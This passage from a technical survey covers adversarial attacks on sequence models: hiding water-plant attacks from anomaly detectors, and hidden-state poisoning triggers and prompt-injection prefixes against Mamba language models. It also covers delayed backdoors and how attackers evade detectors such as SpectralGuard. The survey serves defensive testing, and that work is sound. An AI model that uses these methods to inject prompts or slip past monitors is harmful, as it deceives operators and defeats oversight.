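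| Signals monitored | Attacks detected | Detected attacks then hidden | Signals altered, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 continuous | 24 | 23 | 2.87 |
| 26 continuous and discrete | 29 | 27 | 3.74 |

With continuous signals only, attacks that had raised alarms on six or more signals required altering an average of 5.63 signals, and the others required an average of 1.4. In one attack on a tank, four sensors triggered alarms, but altering one level sensor stopped all four alarms. The LSTM used that sensor to predict the others, so false level readings also changed its flow predictions. If a tester finds several attacks that depend on the same sensor, that dependence is a candidate failure mode.

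Simpler deceptions were difficult because the sensor readings had to agree with each other. Reporting a constant water level still raised an alarm because the level no longer matched the rest of the plant. Zizzo and colleagues also tried replacing readings with ones recorded at the same time on an earlier day. With all 26 signals monitored, this method required altering 10.26 signals on average and failed on six attacks. When the adversary could alter only continuous signals, the method worked on just two attacks, because the old readings contradicted the current states of the pumps and valves.

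The gradient was also less reliable than in a classifier. Changing a reading alters the LSTM's next prediction, but it also alters the value the detector compares with the previous prediction. A step that should have reduced the error often increased it, and in one case the best step was opposite to the direction the gradient indicated, so Zizzo and colleagues had to search for a suitable step size each time. A standard attack with fixed steps might have failed and made the detector look robust.

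Three attempts failed because of noise in the sensors that the adversary did not control, even though the search left a margin by aiming for 90% or 95% of the alarm threshold. Apart from this noise, the adversary knew how the plant would behave throughout the attack, which is a generous assumption. When Zizzo and colleagues trained a second detector of the same design, 18 of the 23 successful perturbations of continuous signals still worked, as did 15 of the 27 for mixed signals, so much of the weakness does not depend on one particular set of weights.

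In *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022) let the attacker change only one variable. They attacked classifiers that identify the type of fault in the Tennessee Eastman chemical process and in steel plates. On the chemical process, their success rate was close to that of the most effective gradient attack they tested, which alters every variable, and on the steel plates it was higher. They also used the attack to compare how vulnerable different variables and fault types are, which can help engineers decide which instruments to protect or duplicate. However, the altered variable may be inconsistent with the rest. If a temperature reading rises and no other variable responds, a simple check might reject the reading.

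### Passing a rule checker as well

Many plants check their data against rules. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks on an LSTM detector using records from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, where a rule checker also examined the records. One of the checker's 23 rules requires the inlet valve to be open within 12 seconds if the water level in the first tank is at or below 500 mm. The paper also describes attacks on a detector for a water-distribution testbed that had no rule checker.

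The attack was a form of FGSM adapted to mixed data. It changed scaled sensor readings by 1% or 10% and changed valve and pump states in whole steps, because a pump is either on or off. Clipping kept every value within its range. The direction of the change depended on the record, so that normal operation looked abnormal and real attacks looked normal.

| Change | Accuracy, water treatment | Accuracy, water distribution |
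|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 71.4% |
| Sensors by 1% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Sensors by 10% | 48.8% | 49.9% |
| Sensors by 1%, plus valves and pumps | 51.9% | 33.3% |
| Sensors by 10%, plus valves and pumps | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| As above, adjusted to pass the rule checker | 39.6% | – |

Without the final adjustment, the rule checker caught 88% of the altered records. On the records it missed, the detector's accuracy was 86.1%, almost as high as without an attack. The attack computed only from the detector's gradients was therefore nearly useless against the two defences together.

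Jia and colleagues then used a genetic algorithm to search for combinations of valve and pump settings that passed the rules. The algorithm left the sensor readings as they were and received only a pass or fail from the checker. On SWaT, the only plant with a rule checker, accuracy fell by 49.8 percentage points to 39.6%, a loss of 56% of the original accuracy. Jia and colleagues summarise their results as a reduction of over 50% on average.

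Most of the new errors were false alarms. The detector still flagged 76% of the attack records, down from 86%. But only 14% of its alarms were correct, down from 96%, so an operator would soon stop trusting it.

The accuracy figures are also hard to compare because Jia and colleagues recomputed the correct labels after altering the data. If precision and recall refer to the attack records, the published figures imply that attack records made up about 60% of the data before the change and about 12% after it. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from the relabeling.

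A single rule, which links a chemical reading to two pumps, accounted for 71% of the altered records that the rule checker caught, and seven rules never caught anything.

### When a disguised fault stops being a fault

An adversarial perturbation meant to disguise a fault can remove the fault instead. *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* (Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an attack that closes valves to cut off a water supply. If the perturbation changes the valve settings back to open, the detector correctly reports normal operation, so this shouldn't be counted as a detector failure.

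Perales Gómez and colleagues therefore trained two additional classifiers, both based on decision trees, and discarded every altered sample that both classified as normal. This removed about 10% of the apparent successes against an LSTM and 15% of those against a one-dimensional convolutional network, which applies the same small filters along the time axis. They report that keeping these samples would have made both models look about twice as robust. The check is imperfect because an altered sample can also fool the additional classifiers.

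Both networks classified samples from the Tennessee Eastman process, and each sample contained 52 variables over five time steps. The attack was a version of the basic iterative method (BIM) that stopped as soon as the network classified a faulty sample as normal. It could alter every variable and did not clip the altered values to a physical range.

| | LSTM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
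| F1 score on unaltered data (1 is perfect) | 0.929 | 0.976 |
| Trainable weights | 2,453 | 12,597 |
| Faulty samples that the attack made look normal | about 66% | about 75% |
| Median relative change needed | 0.601 | 1.110 |

The relative change is the size of the perturbation divided by the size of the sample. Because the data are standardised, a sample's size is its distance from the average state of the plant. A relative change of 0.601 therefore means that the perturbation is about 60% of that distance, not that the instrument readings changed by 60%.

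By this measure the LSTM was easier to fool. A separate estimate of the distance to the nearest error was half as large for the LSTM, at 0.023 compared with 0.046. However, the attack succeeded on a smaller share of the LSTM's samples, and the median leaves out failed attempts. The convolutional network was also five times as large, and its training included dropout, which randomly switches off units to prevent overfitting. One LSTM needed smaller changes than one convolutional network in this experiment, but recurrence may not be the reason.

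### Stored data and hardware

All of these experiments applied their computed perturbations to recorded or simulated data, not to working sensors. Fink and colleagues altered recorded beam data, and the Tennessee Eastman process exists only as a simulation. The SWaT records come from real equipment and include 36 attacks carried out on it, but Jia and colleagues and Zizzo and colleagues added their perturbations to the files afterwards.

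The evidence for wearables is equally limited. Kurniawan and colleagues reviewed 127 papers and found none that physically validated attacks on wearable motion sensors. They report hardware tests only for systems that sense people or objects through WiFi or radar, with success rates of 70% to 97%. These rates are not all comparable, because the survey also gives 97% as the accuracy with which cheap reflective tags manipulated a radar's distance estimates, not as the share of activities that a classifier mislabels. The attacks on activity data described earlier therefore show how the models respond to altered numbers, but it remains untested whether shaking, heating or interference could produce those numbers in a wristband.

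How much stored data can show also depends on where the false readings enter. In the study by Zizzo and colleagues, only the detector receives them. The plant's controllers still receive the true values, so the plant would behave as it did in the recording. Jia and colleagues assume that the adversary alters readings on their way to the controllers. In a running plant, the controllers would react to the false values by opening valves or starting pumps, and later readings would no longer match the recording. Jia and colleagues did not test whether their attack could damage the plant.

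Zizzo and colleagues cite an earlier study of a different kind of detector that imposed the stricter condition that false readings both deceive the detector and make the controllers carry out the intended physical attack. Its researchers found no effective perturbation, even with full knowledge of the detector and the plant's future states.

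## Types of failure that attacks reveal

Engineers have to sort the failing inputs that attacks find by type of failure before they can repair a model or warn its users. Researchers have published several ways to do this, each for a different purpose.

### Errors at a point, in a region and everywhere

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) gives definitions for describing how a robot controller's errors are spread over its inputs. These definitions use a loss L, a threshold η above which the loss counts as an error, and the finite set D of all pairs of sensor input x and correct output y.

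| Error | Condition |
|---|---|
| Transient | L is above η at one point and below η at every other point within a distance ε |
| Systematic | L is above η at every point of D |
| Conditional | The average of L is above η within some region of D and below η outside it |

Suppose a model estimates the water level in a tank from a pressure sensor while the tank fills, and an estimate counts as wrong if it is off by more than 2 cm. The table shows the true levels and the estimates made by three faulty models.

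| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True level (cm) | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
| Transient error | 20 | 21 | 22 | 31 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
| Systematic error | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 |
| Conditional error | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 20 | 21 | 22 |

The average error is 1 cm for the model with the transient error, 5 cm for the one with the systematic error and 1.9 cm for the one with the conditional error. A test based only on the average would pass the models with the transient and conditional errors.

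The definition of "transient" refers to neighbouring inputs, not to time, so if the water stayed at 23 cm for an hour, the transient error would last an hour. The definition also depends on the finite precision of sensors, because a network's output changes continuously with its input, and in exact arithmetic an error could not be confined to a single point.

Lechner and colleagues prove that transient and systematic errors are special cases of conditional ones. A systematic error affects a region that covers all of D. A transient error affects a single point, which they compare only with its neighbours instead of with the rest of D. Both steps stretch the definition slightly, the first because it leaves nothing outside the region to average. The proof is best read as showing that the three kinds of error differ in the size of the region affected.

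A conditional error is close to a failure mode, but its definition allows any region, so a tester could group every failing input, whatever the causes, and call the group a region. The label is useful only if the tester can describe the region without mentioning the errors, for example as "levels above 24 cm". Lechner and colleagues use the definitions to predict where adversarial training causes new errors in robots.

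### Intentional and unintentional failures

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) sorts failures by whether someone meant to cause them. In an intentional failure, an adversary tries to change the system's output or to steal the model or its training data. In an unintentional failure, the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome" without being attacked.

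Most of the eleven intentional failures on their list involve theft, tampering with the model or its training, or ordinary software exploits. The entries that correspond to adversarial inputs are perturbation attacks and their physical versions. The six unintentional failures include common corruptions, such as noise and tilting, and distributional shift, in which the system runs under conditions unlike those in its tests.

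The list gives engineers, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary. For each attack, it records whether the attacker needs inside knowledge of the model and whether the attacker exceeds a normal user's access, which matters legally. Microsoft, where two of the researchers worked, used the list to change how its engineers assess threats before deployment.

The division between intentional and unintentional failures is less useful for repairing a model. A phone tilted by 10 degrees gives the same readings whether it slipped or someone turned it on purpose, and the classifier makes the same mistake. The definition of unintentional failure also requires a formally correct output, which doesn't fit some of the entries listed under it, such as a classifier mislabeling a noisy recording.

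### An ordering by three questions

There is no generally accepted taxonomy of failures in sequence models or time series. Work on time series mostly classifies attacks instead. Baronov and colleagues use the usual categories of attacker's access, measure of distortion and principle of the attack. *ReLATE+* (2025) sorts altered signals into two groups so that a system can switch to a model that better withstands each group. One group contains signals altered by gradient methods such as FGSM and BIM, and the other contains signals altered by methods that search for small or sparse changes or explore the decision boundary. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) classifies developers' mistakes, such as choosing a recurrent network for a task that needs a convolutional one.

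This reference therefore uses its own ordering, based on what goes wrong in the output, when the failure appears, and what inside the model explains it.

The output can go wrong in five ways. The simplest is a **wrong class**. Deka and colleagues attacked a GRU, which then labelled sitting as standing. The harm depends on how the label is used. Lechner and colleagues attacked a network that steers a robot by selecting one of seven movements from a laser scan. With a large object 10 cm in front of the robot, the network output "forward".

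An attack can **push a forecast up or down**, making it consistently too high or too low. *Targeted Manipulation* (2025), a study of attacks on financial forecasts, describes a variant of BIM that moves the forecast towards a target above or below the recorded price. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) examines large pretrained forecasting models and sets targets by rescaling a series and adding a bias that can vary over time. Such errors also occur without an attack. *Fibres of Failure* (2018) reports groups of inputs on which a metallurgical model consistently predicted temperatures almost 100 °C too high or too low.

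Most studies of attacks on forecasts report the root-mean-square error, which doesn't show whether a forecast is too high or too low. A forecast that is 0.1 too high at every step has the same root-mean-square error as one that alternates between 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low. Someone who buys electricity by the day would lose money on the first forecast, while the errors in the second would largely cancel out. The average signed error distinguishes the two, since it is 0.1 for the first and 0 for the second.

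A **missed alarm** is technically a misclassification, but it is a separate type here because people have little reason to check a system that reports normal operation. For example, Zizzo and colleagues hid recorded attacks on a water-treatment plant from an LSTM detector.

A **broken rule** is an output that would be wrong whatever the correct answer was, such as a chess move from an empty square. Testers can recognise this failure without a labelled answer. Engineers could write similar rules for a machine, for example that a closed tank's estimated level cannot rise while its inlets are shut.

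The last kind of failure is **no reaction to a change that matters**. The usual attacks cannot find it because they search for small changes that alter the model's output, on the assumption that the correct output stays the same. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) searched for this failure in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*. Guided by doctors, and partly with gradient ascent, they generated records of intensive-care patients whose predicted risk of death should be high. Each record covers 48 hours and 17 vital signs, and the models tested included two LSTM designs and a transformer.

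The models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in these test cases. TechTarget reported that they raised no alerts for abnormally slow breathing or low blood sugar. In one of the two intensive-care datasets, only 13.2% of patients had died, so an ordinary test set drawn from it contains few critical cases, and a model can score well while missing them.

### When the failure shows

Some failures appear immediately and stop when the disturbance ends. At CERN, an isolated error disappears when the window moves forward by one reading. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* found that the readings closest to the forecast tend to be the most vulnerable, so its attacks change the end of the input by default. This works for finding immediate failures, but it misses failures that begin with an early reading.

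A failure can also appear some time after the input that triggers it. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) describes a backdoor in forecasting models that, after a trigger pattern, distorts the forecast at a later time the attacker chooses. On weather data, the best version's error at the targeted times was 3.48, compared with 23.22 for an earlier backdoor method; a lower error means more precise control. The attacker has to plant the backdoor during training, so the experiment shows that a forecaster can learn a delayed response, but not that input changes alone would cause one in an ordinary model.

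A lasting failure continues after the readings return to normal, for instance because the disturbance overwrote part of the hidden state. To find one, a tester can run the model on a clean signal and on a copy disturbed only in its first half, then compare the outputs for the second half. If the software resets the state for every window, a disturbed reading affects only the windows that contain it, so its influence lasts at most 2.56 seconds in the activity classifier. Lasting failures are therefore mainly a risk for models that carry their state from one window to the next.

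### What inside the model accounts for the failure

Failures can have internal causes, such as saturated units or heavy dependence on one sensor. To look for such causes, Pias and colleagues compared the average activation of an LSTM's units when a vital sign was normal and when it was critical. A small difference suggests that the network barely detects the change. However, the measure has no standard threshold, and a large difference would not show that the network uses this information to produce its output.

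*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, February 2026) examines transformers that predict the next chess move from the list of moves so far. The models aren't shown the board, so they have to infer where the pieces are from the moves. Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if it predicts a legal move after every legal sequence that leaves one available, so a single such sequence followed by an illegal prediction disproves soundness.

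They trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, using six collections of games and four training objectives. In each test, the adversary played white and the model played black. The adversary had to play legal moves, so the rules of chess took the place of a perturbation budget. It succeeded if the model predicted an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over. The strongest adversary, the illegal move oracle, looks one move ahead:

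choose the legal move a that maximises max P(b | s, a) over all illegal replies b

Here s is the game so far and P is the probability the model assigns to a reply. The oracle is greedy, like Deka and colleagues' online attack, but it needs only the model's probabilities, not gradients.

The board state oracle instead tries to cause errors in a probe, a simple classifier that reads the contents of each square from the model's last layer. Adversarial detours, a method by Vafa and colleagues, plays the legal move to which the model gives the lowest probability. One baseline plays a random legal move, and another plays the legal move to which the model gives the highest probability. Each adversary played from 1,000 openings from the model's training games. The table gives success rates against models trained to predict the next token, which is one square of a move. In the last column, 60 random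 legal moves replaced the opening from the training games.

| Adversary | 500,000 random games | 10 million random games | 16 million human games | Human games, unfamiliar opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal move oracle | 99.6% | 97.2% | about 39% | 86.4% |
| Board state oracle | 88.6% | 54.1% | about 6% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial detours | 94.6% | 51.6% | about 7% | 37.4% |
| Random move | 95.4% | 67.3% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
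| Model's likeliest move | 41.9% | 17.2% | 28.7% | 35.1% |

None of the models was sound. The model trained on 10 million random games predicted a legal move 99.86% of the time on unseen games, but it failed in 97.2% of games against the illegal move oracle. Part of the gap arises because the first figure counts moves and the second counts games. At 99.86% per move, about 7% of 50-move runs would contain an illegal move. The oracle's search accounts for most of the remaining gap.

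The model trained on human games seemed much safer until it was tested on an unfamiliar opening. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it had learned to play good moves, which kept the game in familiar positions. Good play may also have given it fewer chances to err by shortening its games. Against a random opponent, its games averaged 50 moves, compared with 132 for a version trained to give equal probability to all legal moves, a difference that success rates alone don't show.

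Many models also failed abruptly once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data. This is a failure mode because it recurred across models and occurs on a set of inputs that anyone can describe in advance.

### Errors on the probed board

If the models chose their moves by consulting the board that the probe reads, confusing the probe should have produced illegal moves. The board state oracle did raise the probe's error, but it was often less effective than random play. Three further results suggest that the probed board had little to do with the moves:

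- Training a model together with its probe raised the probe's accuracy to nearly 100% on the larger datasets but hardly improved soundness. On the 10 million random games, the illegal move oracle's success rate was 97.6%, compared with 97.2% without the joint training.
- The gradients of the probe's loss and the move prediction's loss were almost perpendicular, so the two tasks seemed to use separate parts of the last layer.
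- For the model trained on human games, only 19% of the illegal moves under the board state oracle would have been legal on the probed board. In the other 81% of cases, the probe's board already ruled the move out. (The text describes this share the other way round, but only the table's caption fits the conclusion.)

Earlier studies of models trained on board games argued that the board state a probe decodes does influence the model's next move. The chess result does not settle whether this is true, because the probe read only the last layer. A model might use a representation of the board in an earlier layer but not in the last one. The experiment does show that a probe's accuracy is poor evidence of why a model succeeds or fails.

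Balogh and Jelasity also sorted the errors into seven types. Only two, moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece, clearly indicate that the model represents the board incorrectly. The most common types, such as moving a pinned or blocked piece, could come from either an incorrect board representation or poor knowledge of the rules. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, the illegal move oracle forced an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false end of the game in 50.2%, so its high success rate combines two different failures.

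The findings held for another 24 models with the LLaMA architecture. They also held when the models drew each token at random from their four most likely choices. In that test, the oracle's success against the human-games model rose to 65.4%, so the errors were not limited to the most likely prediction. All 48 models were transformers, but nobody has repeated the experiment on recurrent networks.

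### Which failing inputs belong together

Researchers can group failing inputs by similarity. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) extract features from misclassified images with a pretrained network, cluster images with similar features and errors, and count each cluster as one fault. They call the notion of a fault "elusive" in neural networks and treat the count as an estimate. Later work, including *DeepGD* (2023), *TEASMA* (2023) and *CAFD* (2026), adopted the method. All three cite the same earlier experiments, in which researchers inspected heatmaps of the clusters, as evidence that each cluster has one cause.

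The feature extractor learned from photographs, so a tester of sensor models has to choose other features, and that choice, including the units, can decide how the failures are grouped. Suppose four failing windows cover every combination of two walking speeds, 0.8 and 1.6 metres per second, and two phone positions, upright and tilted by 20 degrees. If speed is measured in metres per second, the windows differ by 0.8 in speed and 20 in tilt, so a clustering program groups them by tilt. Changing the unit to centimetres per second raises the speed difference to 80, and the program groups them by speed instead. Scaling both features to run from 0 to 1 makes the differences equal and leaves no reason to prefer either grouping.

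Grouping failures by the incorrect output they produce is simpler but can merge separate problems. *Fibres of Failure* used activations inside a convolutional network to find 39 failure modes on noisy images of digits. Images of 5s fell into three main groups, all of which the network tended to classify as 8s. Similarly, in *FailureAtlas* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in the software that serves language models, two faults produce the same error code, but one needs a change in the client and the other a change on the server.

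*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) aims to group recordings of robot failures by cause rather than appearance. Each recording includes the moments before and after the failure, and each group has a name, a description and a frequency. When several causes form a chain, the tester has to decide which one to name. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), which sorts failures of AI agents, assigns each failure to its earliest cause. If a loose strap tilts a phone, and the tilt shifts the readings enough to make the classifier err, a tester following this rule would name the strap. An engineer who can change only the classifier might reasonably name its sensitivity to tilt instead.

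Testers can check a grouping of failures by planting a fault, because they then know the cause. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the researchers trained an image classifier to tell castles from palaces by whether the sky was cloudy, to see whether their tests would find the fault. A tester could plant a similar fault in an activity classifier, for instance by tilting the phone in every training example of standing, and see whether the resulting failures are grouped together.

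Testers can also treat two failures as one mode if the same repair removes both. *Fibres of Failure* proposes a separate correction for each group of failures. In the temperature model, subtracting a group's average error improved the predictions but did not remove the cause. Whether two failures count as one mode also depends on which repair is used. Correcting the readings for tilt would fix only the failures caused by tilt. Retraining on recordings from many more people might fix both those and the failures on slow walkers, which would make two modes look like one.

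*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) builds a taxonomy from records of a system's runs and states that there is no hidden true taxonomy for such a method to recover. On two benchmarks, its structured taxonomy scored 3.3 and 1.7 percentage points higher than a plain list of failures, but neither difference was statistically conclusive. Testers can compare the number of failure modes in two models only if they used the same features, clustering settings and criterion for deciding that failures share a cause or repair.

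## Failures of the model's memory

If a disturbance erases the state of a recurrent network or a state space model, the model will lack information it needs to answer correctly, even if every later reading is correct. A transformer keeps earlier readings available, so it does not fail in the same way.

### How an input can set the forgetting rate

Take an SSM whose state is a single number:

h(t) = a · h(t−1) + b · x(t)

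Each step multiplies the old state by a. After six steps, about 74% of the old state remains if a = 0.95, but only 0.0064% if a = 0.2.

Mamba, unlike older SSMs, computes a from the current input:

a(t) = exp(−k · Δ(t)), with Δ(t) = ln(1 + exp(w · x(t) + c))

Training fixes w, c and the positive number k. The logarithm turns any score w · x(t) + c into a positive step size Δ, and a larger Δ means faster forgetting. With k = 1, a score of about −3 gives a = 0.95 and a score of about 1.4 gives a = 0.2. An input that holds the score at 1.4 for six steps therefore erases almost everything in memory.

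The weight on new content also depends on Δ. With k = 1, it is proportional to 1 − a, which rises from 0.05 to 0.8 as a falls from 0.95 to 0.2. The input that erases the old state therefore also writes itself into the new one. This is useful at a real boundary, such as when a person stops walking and lies down, but it is a failure when an input triggers it while the model still needs the old state.

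Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, turn this into an attack. Consider inputs whose forgetting factors never exceed some ρ below 1. After L of them, at most a fraction ρ^L of the old state remains. Let m be the largest contribution that any of these inputs can make to the state in one step. If the last input makes that contribution, it outweighs the remains of the old state once

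L > log(‖h‖ / m) / log(1/ρ)

If the old state is 100 times as large as m, the attack needs 3 inputs when ρ = 0.2 and 90 when ρ = 0.95.

Every a(t) in Mamba lies below 1, so ordinary inputs also satisfy the argument's condition, and a long enough stretch of ordinary text would erase the state too. A short attack is possible only if some inputs have a small ρ. The real state contains many numbers with different forgetting factors, and ρ is the largest of these factors, so the attack has to speed up forgetting in all the numbers at once.

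To check that such inputs exist, Le Mercier and colleagues built sequences of six tokens (words or pieces of words) for Mamba-2.8b, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. At each position they tried 1,000 random tokens and compared the model's state after reading a text followed by the sequence with its state after reading the sequence alone. They kept the token that brought the two states closest together. With the best sequence, the cosine between the states was 0.997, so they pointed in almost the same direction whether or not the model had read the text. They measured this only in the first of the model's many layers.

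### A test with paper abstracts

Le Mercier and colleagues measured the effect on answers using 120 abstracts of machine learning papers. With help from a language model, they wrote one true and one false statement about each abstract. The tested model reads one abstract, then up to six unrelated ones, and then judges the two statements about the first. An attack inserts a short trigger directly after the first abstract. The seven simple triggers are ordinary sentences that can be written without access to the model. Most of them imitate a system message or a finished answer.

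The score corrects for guessing:

score = max(0, (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5)

A model that guesses scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Some prompts also began with a warning to ignore requests to forget, or included, before the questions, a reminder that named the first abstract. The table gives the range over the seven triggers.

| Model | Design | Setting | No trigger | With a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
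| Mamba-2.8b | SSM | plain | 0.242 | 0.017 to 0.200 |
| Pythia-2.8b | transformer | plain | 0.033 | 0.004 to 0.138 |
| SmolLM3-3B | transformer, tuned to follow instructions | plain | 1.000 | 0.983 to 1.000 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | hybrid, tuned to follow instructions | plain | 1.000 | 0.992 to 1.000 |
| Mamba-2.8b | SSM | reminder | 0.275 | 0.083 to 0.275 |
| Mamba-2-2.7b | SSM | reminder | 0.117 | 0.058 to 0.267 |
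| Nemotron-3-Nano | hybrid, tuned to follow instructions | reminder | 0.892 | 0.683 to 1.000 |

In the plain setting, the triggers lowered Mamba's score by 62% on average. This corresponds to a drop in accuracy from 62.1% to about 54.5%, or about 18 of 240 answers. The effect is small but probably real. When Le Mercier and colleagues pooled the four combinations of warning and reminder, five of the seven triggers significantly lowered accuracy, by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points. The other two had no significant effect.

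The comparison with transformers is much weaker. Pythia, which has the same size and training data as Mamba, scored close to chance before the attack, so the attack could hardly lower its score. Its score rose above 0.2 only once, when a trigger and the reminder were used together. Le Mercier and colleagues added SmolLM3 to answer this objection, but the questions were so easy for SmolLM3 that it could have lost some information and still answered correctly. It had also been trained to follow instructions, which may have taught it to ignore misleading text.

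Jamba's results make this second explanation more plausible. Seven eighths of its layers are Mamba layers, yet the simple triggers had no effect on it, as with SmolLM3. Le Mercier and colleagues attribute this to Jamba's attention layers, but its 52 billion parameters and its instruction training may matter as much. They know of no openly available Mamba model of similar size with such training, so they base their claim about architecture on the mechanism, not this comparison. Easier questions, on which Mamba and Pythia both scored around 0.8, would make a fairer test.

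Another result supports the view that the models were not simply following an instruction to forget. In a wider search, a trigger containing a notice that the earlier text was deleted lowered Mamba's score by 7.5 percentage points. A nearly identical trigger, with a notice that the text was safely stored, still lowered it by 5.4 points. The trigger's format therefore caused most of the drop. This is consistent with the trigger erasing the model's memory, but a fake answer in the middle of a prompt might also confuse a model about which text the questions refer to.

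At least some of the information that Mamba failed to use after a trigger was probably still in its state. Adding a reminder after the trigger raised Mamba's score under all seven triggers, in one case from 0.017 to 0.150. The reminder gave only the abstract's title, so it could not have restored content that had been erased.

### Optimised triggers and a scoring error

Le Mercier and colleagues then used a genetic algorithm to optimise the triggers. The optimised triggers overwrote the first layer's state more completely than those from the random search, but most of them lowered the benchmark score less than the simple ones did. Overwriting one layer's state is evidently not enough to make the whole model fail.

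They looked for the missing part in the later layers and found a correlation of −0.97 between the benchmark score and the size of layer 29's output just after the trigger. When the algorithm maximised this size instead, its best trigger reduced Mamba's score to 0.117, lower than the scores for six of the seven simple triggers, though only in the setting with the reminder.

The correlation is unreliable. For one simple trigger, the program that read the model's answers cut off their first letter, so "True" became "rue" and every answer counted as wrong. Le Mercier and colleagues describe this error and give the corrected score, which is as high as the score without a trigger. Recalculated from their published values, the correlation is −0.97 only if that trigger keeps its false score of 0. It is about −0.1 with the corrected score, and −0.94 if that trigger is left out, which leaves seven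 points. The successful optimisation is better evidence that layer 29 matters, although its triggers may have changed other layers too.

The same error distorted the results of an automated search, in which another language model proposed triggers and received their scores. Of the 146 triggers it tried on Mamba, 38 seemed to reduce accuracy to nearly zero only because of the missing letter. A model that is guessing gets half of such questions right, so an accuracy near zero is a reason to check the scoring program first.

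On Mamba-2, a later version of the architecture, the automated search found 37 triggers out of 95 that reduced the score to 0. Le Mercier and colleagues call this a collapse, but the model's accuracy fell only about 10 percentage points, from about 56% before the attack to around 46%, which is close to guessing.

### Hybrids under attack

One optimised trigger, which contained a special end-of-text token, reduced Jamba's score from 1 to 0. Pythia, a pure transformer, also scored 0 with this trigger, but its score was already low without it. Three instruction-tuned transformers resisted the trigger. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that the failure probably has several causes and is not specific to recurrence. Nemotron, which has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, was almost unaffected by the end-of-text token alone.

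The evidence offered as specific to SSMs comes from prompt injection, in which text inside a document gives the model new instructions. A prefix similar to the triggers raised the success rate of such instructions on Jamba from 0.490 to 0.743. On Llama models, which are transformers, the prefix raised the rate from 0.403 to 0.510 for the model with 8 billion parameters and lowered it from 0.272 to 0.165 for the one with 70 billion.

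But that prefix combined several tricks, including an instruction to ignore earlier instructions, which made the large Llama more resistant. The fake answer alone raised success by a factor of 1.46 on both Jamba and the large Llama. Since the trick most closely tied to the memory failure had about the same relative effect on Llama, which has no recurrent state, these results don't show that Jamba's state had lost anything.

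### Monitoring the state update

Le Mercier and colleagues' detector, *CLASP* (2026), looks for erasure in the model's internal values by passing the outputs of Mamba's layers to a small classifier. It reached an F1 score of 0.993 on documents and averaged 0.916 on triggers structured differently from those in its training data. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught.

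*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) monitors forgetting directly by tracking the spectral radius of the state update, which in Mamba is the largest forgetting factor in a layer. Bonetto reports that a gradient attack on a 130-million-parameter Mamba model lowered the radius from 0.98 to 0.32 and accuracy on a memory task from 72.3% to 19.8%. The simplest detector measures the radius in one layer, while the full version combines several measurements from all 24 layers.

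| Detector | Attacker | F1 | Attacks caught | Normal texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | unaware of the detector | 0.619 | 70% | 67% |
| One layer | evades its threshold | 0.370 | 30% | 32% |
| All layers | unaware of the detector | 0.961 | 98% | 6% |
| All layers | evades the one-layer threshold | 0.950 | 96% | 6% |
| All layers | imitates normal values across layers | 0.842 | 80% | 10% |

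Half of the texts in the main test were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would reach an F1 of 0.667, higher than the one-layer version's score. The full version scores much higher, but an attacker who knows how it works gets one attack in five past it. False alarms would also be a burden in use, because if one text in a thousand were an attack, even the 6% rate would produce about 60 false alarms for each attack.

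The attacks in the detection tests were also a poor proxy for memory erasure. Bonetto made them by shuffling words and compared them with normal sentences from Wikipedia, so the detector may have learned to recognise scrambled text. In the one-layer test, the average radius was 0.9086 for normal texts and 0.9090 for shuffled ones, so it did not collapse. He also reports that this small model solved 61.3% of a set of school mathematics problems before the attack, far more than expected for its size.

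Bonetto's guarantee that the detector will catch every effective attack assumes that such attacks must lower the spectral radius, which is not always true. Suppose a state has four numbers with forgetting factors of 0.98, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.96, and an attack lowers the last three factors to 0.2. After six steps, the model has lost three of the four numbers, but the radius is still 0.98. Bonetto acknowledges that an attack on selected parts of the state could evade the detector. A tester could instead record every forgetting factor, or at least their distribution.

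### Disturbances that persist or grow

A memory scaled by a constant factor a at each step can't protect true content without also preserving false content. When forgetting is slow, with a = 0.95, 74% of a false reading's contribution remains after six steps, whereas with a = 0.2 almost none does. If a exceeds 1, the false content grows, as in the divergence bound of Deka and colleagues.

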